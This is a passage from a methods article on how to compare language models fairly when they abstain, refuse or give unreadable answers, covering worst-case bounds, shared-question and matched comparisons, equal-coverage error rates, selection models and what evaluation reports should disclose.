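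Knowing why answers are missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a paper on HIV surveys in Malawi, shows that the bounds tighten if one type of missing result is unrelated to the outcome. In the example above, suppose server failures caused 25 of the first model's 40 percentage points of missing answers and affected questions at random. The evaluator can then exclude those questions, which makes the lower bound 42/75, or 56%, and the upper bound 57/75, or 76%. The first model now ranks above the second under any assumption about the remaining abstentions.

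Refusals should rarely be treated as completely random gaps. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals among the causes of such gaps in one simulation, but in another it lists questions that trigger safety mechanisms as a cause of non-random gaps. The second description fits the evidence better, since refusals tend to depend on the subject of a request.

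Recovering as many answers as possible before calculating bounds also helps. Han read the 148 replies from the safety-trained model that the scoring script had rejected and found that 42 chose an option, and that 34 of those choices were stereotyped.

Even a small share of missing answers can matter if the effect under study is small. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's yes-or-no judgments, 7.1% of 84,088 replies were unreadable. Assigning them in the two most extreme ways gave main effects of −0.025 and −0.32 on a standardized scale. The effect was negative in both cases, but its size differed more than tenfold. The paper calls both extremes implausible, because every unreadable reply would have to push the result the same way.

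Worst-case bounds account for uncertainty from missing answers but not from sampling. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared methods of predicting individual people's survey answers. Of its 270 comparisons, 256 had a clear direction under worst-case bounds alone, but only 102 did when the bounds also included uncertainty from the sample of people.

### Questions that both models answered

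An evaluator can also compare two models only on the questions that both answered. Both models are then scored on the same questions, but those questions may not be typical.

In Han's table, both models gave readable answers to 564 questions. The share of stereotyped answers to these questions was 93.4% before safety training and 92.9% after it, so the apparent rise of almost 7 points becomes a fall of half a point. However, these questions are only about a third of those that either model answered, and both models were unusually likely to give stereotyped answers to them. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of questions on which safety training led the model to abstain.

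The shared questions can also be too few to be useful. Han tried to repeat the analysis on the English version of the test, where the base model abstained on 95.6% of the ambiguous questions. Each version of the model had only 46 to 68 answers left, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 25 points.

Adding models shrinks the shared set further. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten models with those of people in the European Social Survey. They kept only the questions that all ten models had answered, which removed 8 of 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 7 of those 8 unanswered. Most of the excluded questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions, where answers would be especially useful to a study of values.

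Wightman and colleagues also published scores for the full set. Restricting the comparison to the shared questions lowered GPT-5.5's agreement with the survey respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.607 to 0.581 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.695 to 0.699. The gap between their scores grew by about a third, but the order of the top six models stayed the same. The researchers asked every question 20 times and used the most common answer. The matching was incomplete, since Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8% of the time on the shared questions.

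### Matched results beside worst cases

*Framing the Narrative* includes an unusually thorough check that uses both methods. One part of the study tested whether models shift their political answers towards the user's views. The researchers wrote 2,700 user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, and put one before each question from national election surveys. They then measured how much each model's average answer on a five-point scale differed between liberal and conservative users. Although this compares answers to two groups of users within one model rather than answers from two models, unequal abstention can distort it in the same way.

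| | Gap, all answers | Gap, matched answers | Pairs kept | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.146 | 1.145 | 99.4% | 1.131 to 1.154 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.121 | 1.084 | 85.6% | 0.769 to 1.427 |
| Command A | 0.828 | 0.809 | 98.6% | 0.797 to 0.855 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.679 | 0.679 | 99.8% | 0.676 to 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.615 | 0.579 | 78.9% | −0.045 to 1.146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.468 | 0.460 | 74.9% | −0.199 to 1.108 |

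The matched figures use only pairs in which the model answered the same question for both a liberal user and an otherwise identical conservative user. They are all close to the figures for all answers. However, the worst-case ranges for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.1 8B include zero, so the missing answers could in principle cancel or reverse the effect for these models.

These ranges are wide because a missing answer could fall anywhere on a scale that spans four points, and answers can be missing on both sides of the comparison. For Claude Haiku 5.5, about 15% of answers are missing for each kind of user, which produces a range of almost 1.2 points.

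The extreme case is unlikely. Under the more realistic assumption that every missing answer was neutral, Claude Haiku 5.5's gap was 0.551. When the researchers repeated the prompts that the model had at first refused, the recovered answers had a gap of 0.472. The answers still missing are probably more like these than like the ones the model gave at once, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 0.615, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Repeating prompts takes little effort and is one of the few ways to learn about answers that a model tends not to give.

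The ranges also limit comparisons between models. GPT-6 Luna appears to adapt to the user slightly more than Claude Haiku 5.5, but Haiku's range contains all of Luna's, so the missing answers could reverse that order. Sampling error aside, DeepSeek V4 Flash adapts more than Luna whatever the missing answers would have been.

### Equal coverage

For tests with right answers, an evaluator can compare error rates after adjusting the models to answer the same share of questions (the same coverage). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the first is not necessarily better at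 deciding when to abstain.

The evaluator first runs both models with no option to abstain and records their confidence in each answer. The evaluator then keeps the same number of answers from each model, starting with the most confident, and compares the error rates. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, DeepSeek had 18% coverage when it could abstain, so a fair comparison at that level would keep the 180 most confident first-phase answers from each model. The comparison depends only on how confidence ranks a model's answers, so calibration errors distort it much less than they distort an estimate of the implicit threshold. Models B and C from the invented example have equal error rates on this test.

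Zhang and colleagues split the error rate further, to separate better answers from better abstention. They compare a model before and after training it to abstain:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it abstains on 50, including 30 of those 40, while its other answers stay the same. The error rate is then 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 1 × 0.6, or 20%. Two different models also differ in r₀, so a lower error rate at equal coverage may simply reflect a lower r₀.

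Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare TruthRL, a method of training models to abstain, with discarding the original model's least confident answers. At equal coverage, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. Of the discarded answers, 59.5% were wrong when confidence was measured by the probability of the answer's words, and 84.6% were wrong when it was measured by whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. With the second measure, the trained models were no better at selecting questions to abstain on, and their remaining advantage came from better answers.

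The main weakness of comparing models at equal coverage is that the result depends on the confidence measure. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen had an error rate of 36.9% at 80% coverage on school science questions when the measure was the average log-probability of the answer, and 27.1% when the model checked its own answer. On a different test, the total log-probability did better than the self-check. A measure that suits one model can therefore make it look better than another, so the evaluator should try at least two measures and see whether the ranking changes.

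An evaluator can also fix the error rate and compare coverage. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) does this across languages, measuring how many questions a model can answer in each African language without exceeding its error rate in English. This version suits a buyer who can tolerate a certain number of errors and wants as many answers as possible. Neither version works well for opinions, because opinions have no error rate.

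### Statistical models of abstention

The most ambitious approach is to model why answers are missing and use that to estimate what they would have been. The simplest version gives more weight to answers on subjects where the language model often abstains. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 72% of the prompts about abortion in *Framing the Narrative*, so each answer it did give on the subject would count about 3.6 times. This works only if the answers it gave about abortion resemble the ones it withheld, and it can't be used for a subject on which a language model never answers, because there is nothing to weight. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) found that weighted estimates were biased and very imprecise when the statistical model of who responds was wrong.

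Adjusting for question difficulty may leave most of the problem unsolved. Pan and Pan knew the true size of their gap, and differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for only 22% to 43% of it.

The economist James Heckman developed a method that also allows for unmeasured causes. As *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) describes it, the first step estimates the chance that each case has an observed outcome, and the second adds a correction based on that chance to the analysis of the outcomes. The method assumes that the unexplained parts of both steps follow normal distributions. It is also hard to use the method to separate a change in who responds from a change in what they say. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) reports this problem even with official turnout figures.

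Evaluators of language models have some advantages over pollsters. They know the full text of every question a model skipped, and they can randomly assign wordings that make abstention more or less likely. If the wording affected how often a model answered but not what it answered, this variation would help separate the two. That is a strong assumption, since paraphrases changed the answers themselves in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

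Researchers who study exams treat the tendency to respond as a trait separate from ability. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) applied this idea to a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a set of mostly mathematical questions, whether people answered depended on their ability, but for the other questions it did so only weakly. Ignoring the missing answers changed the estimated difficulty of the questions and how people were grouped. A similar analysis of language models would need results from many models. An evaluator with only two models will usually learn more from worst-case bounds and a second prompt.

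### When a model drops out

Some evaluators avoid the problem by removing models that abstain too often. This makes the remaining data more complete, but it is a form of selection, so the conclusions apply only to models that tend to answer. Kumaran and colleagues also selected models by abstention rate when they left out Llama 3.1 70B for abstaining too rarely.

*Framing the Narrative* excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from its analysis of user profiles because the model gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts. Most of the missing replies discussed the issue without choosing a rating. Ratings were missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). Matching lowered Gemini's gap from 1.06 to 0.90, a larger change than for any model in the table above. The finding that matching hardly matters is therefore partly a result of excluding the model it affected most.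 The paper does report Gemini's figures in an appendix.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) had the same problem despite an early screen. Hung asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five kinds of prompt. All eight had passed a 50-question test of whether they would engage with such questions, but three later gave too few usable scores for the main analysis. One of the three was Claude, whose developer publishes assessments of its models' welfare. The share of usable replies also varied by kind of prompt, from 71.9% to 92.3%. Hung had decided before collecting the data to name any models that dropped out and to describe the results as conditional on their absence.

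Whether a model passes a fixed cutoff can also depend on details as trivial as the order of the answer options. Han had set a target of at least 93% abstention for the safety-trained model. Across ten orderings, the model's rate ranged from 92.6% to 93.2% and met the target in two. A coverage cutoff could admit or exclude a model just as arbitrarily. Evaluators should set the rule in advance, apply it to average coverage over several option orders, and still publish bounds for the models that fail. In a separate questionnaire, Barmettler kept 66 of 72 models after applying criteria for refusals and completeness, then filled the remaining gaps with the neutral midpoint and checked whether other values changed the result.

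### What to report

For each model, a published comparison should give:

- The exact prompt, including any system prompt, the order of the options, the model's settings and the number of attempts at each question. If models received different wordings, the report should include every wording tried and the rule for choosing among them.
- Coverage, as a count and a percentage, for each condition and major topic. An overall figure can hide a subject on which the model almost never answers.
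- The number of non-answers of each type, separating expressed uncertainty, refusals, two-sided replies, invalid responses and empty or filtered output. These should also be broken down by any group the study compares. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a judge who sees one polite refusal at a time cannot tell that a model refuses one group more often than another.
- Every excluded question, reply and model, with the reason, the date of the rule and whatever results exist for the excluded cases.
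- Results under each analysis: the trait or accuracy among all questions, the share among answers, the worst-case range, the result on shared questions and, for tests with right answers, the error rate at equal coverage. *GYROval* went further and ran 48 versions of its analysis, some leaving refusals out and others replacing them with the most common answer to the same question.
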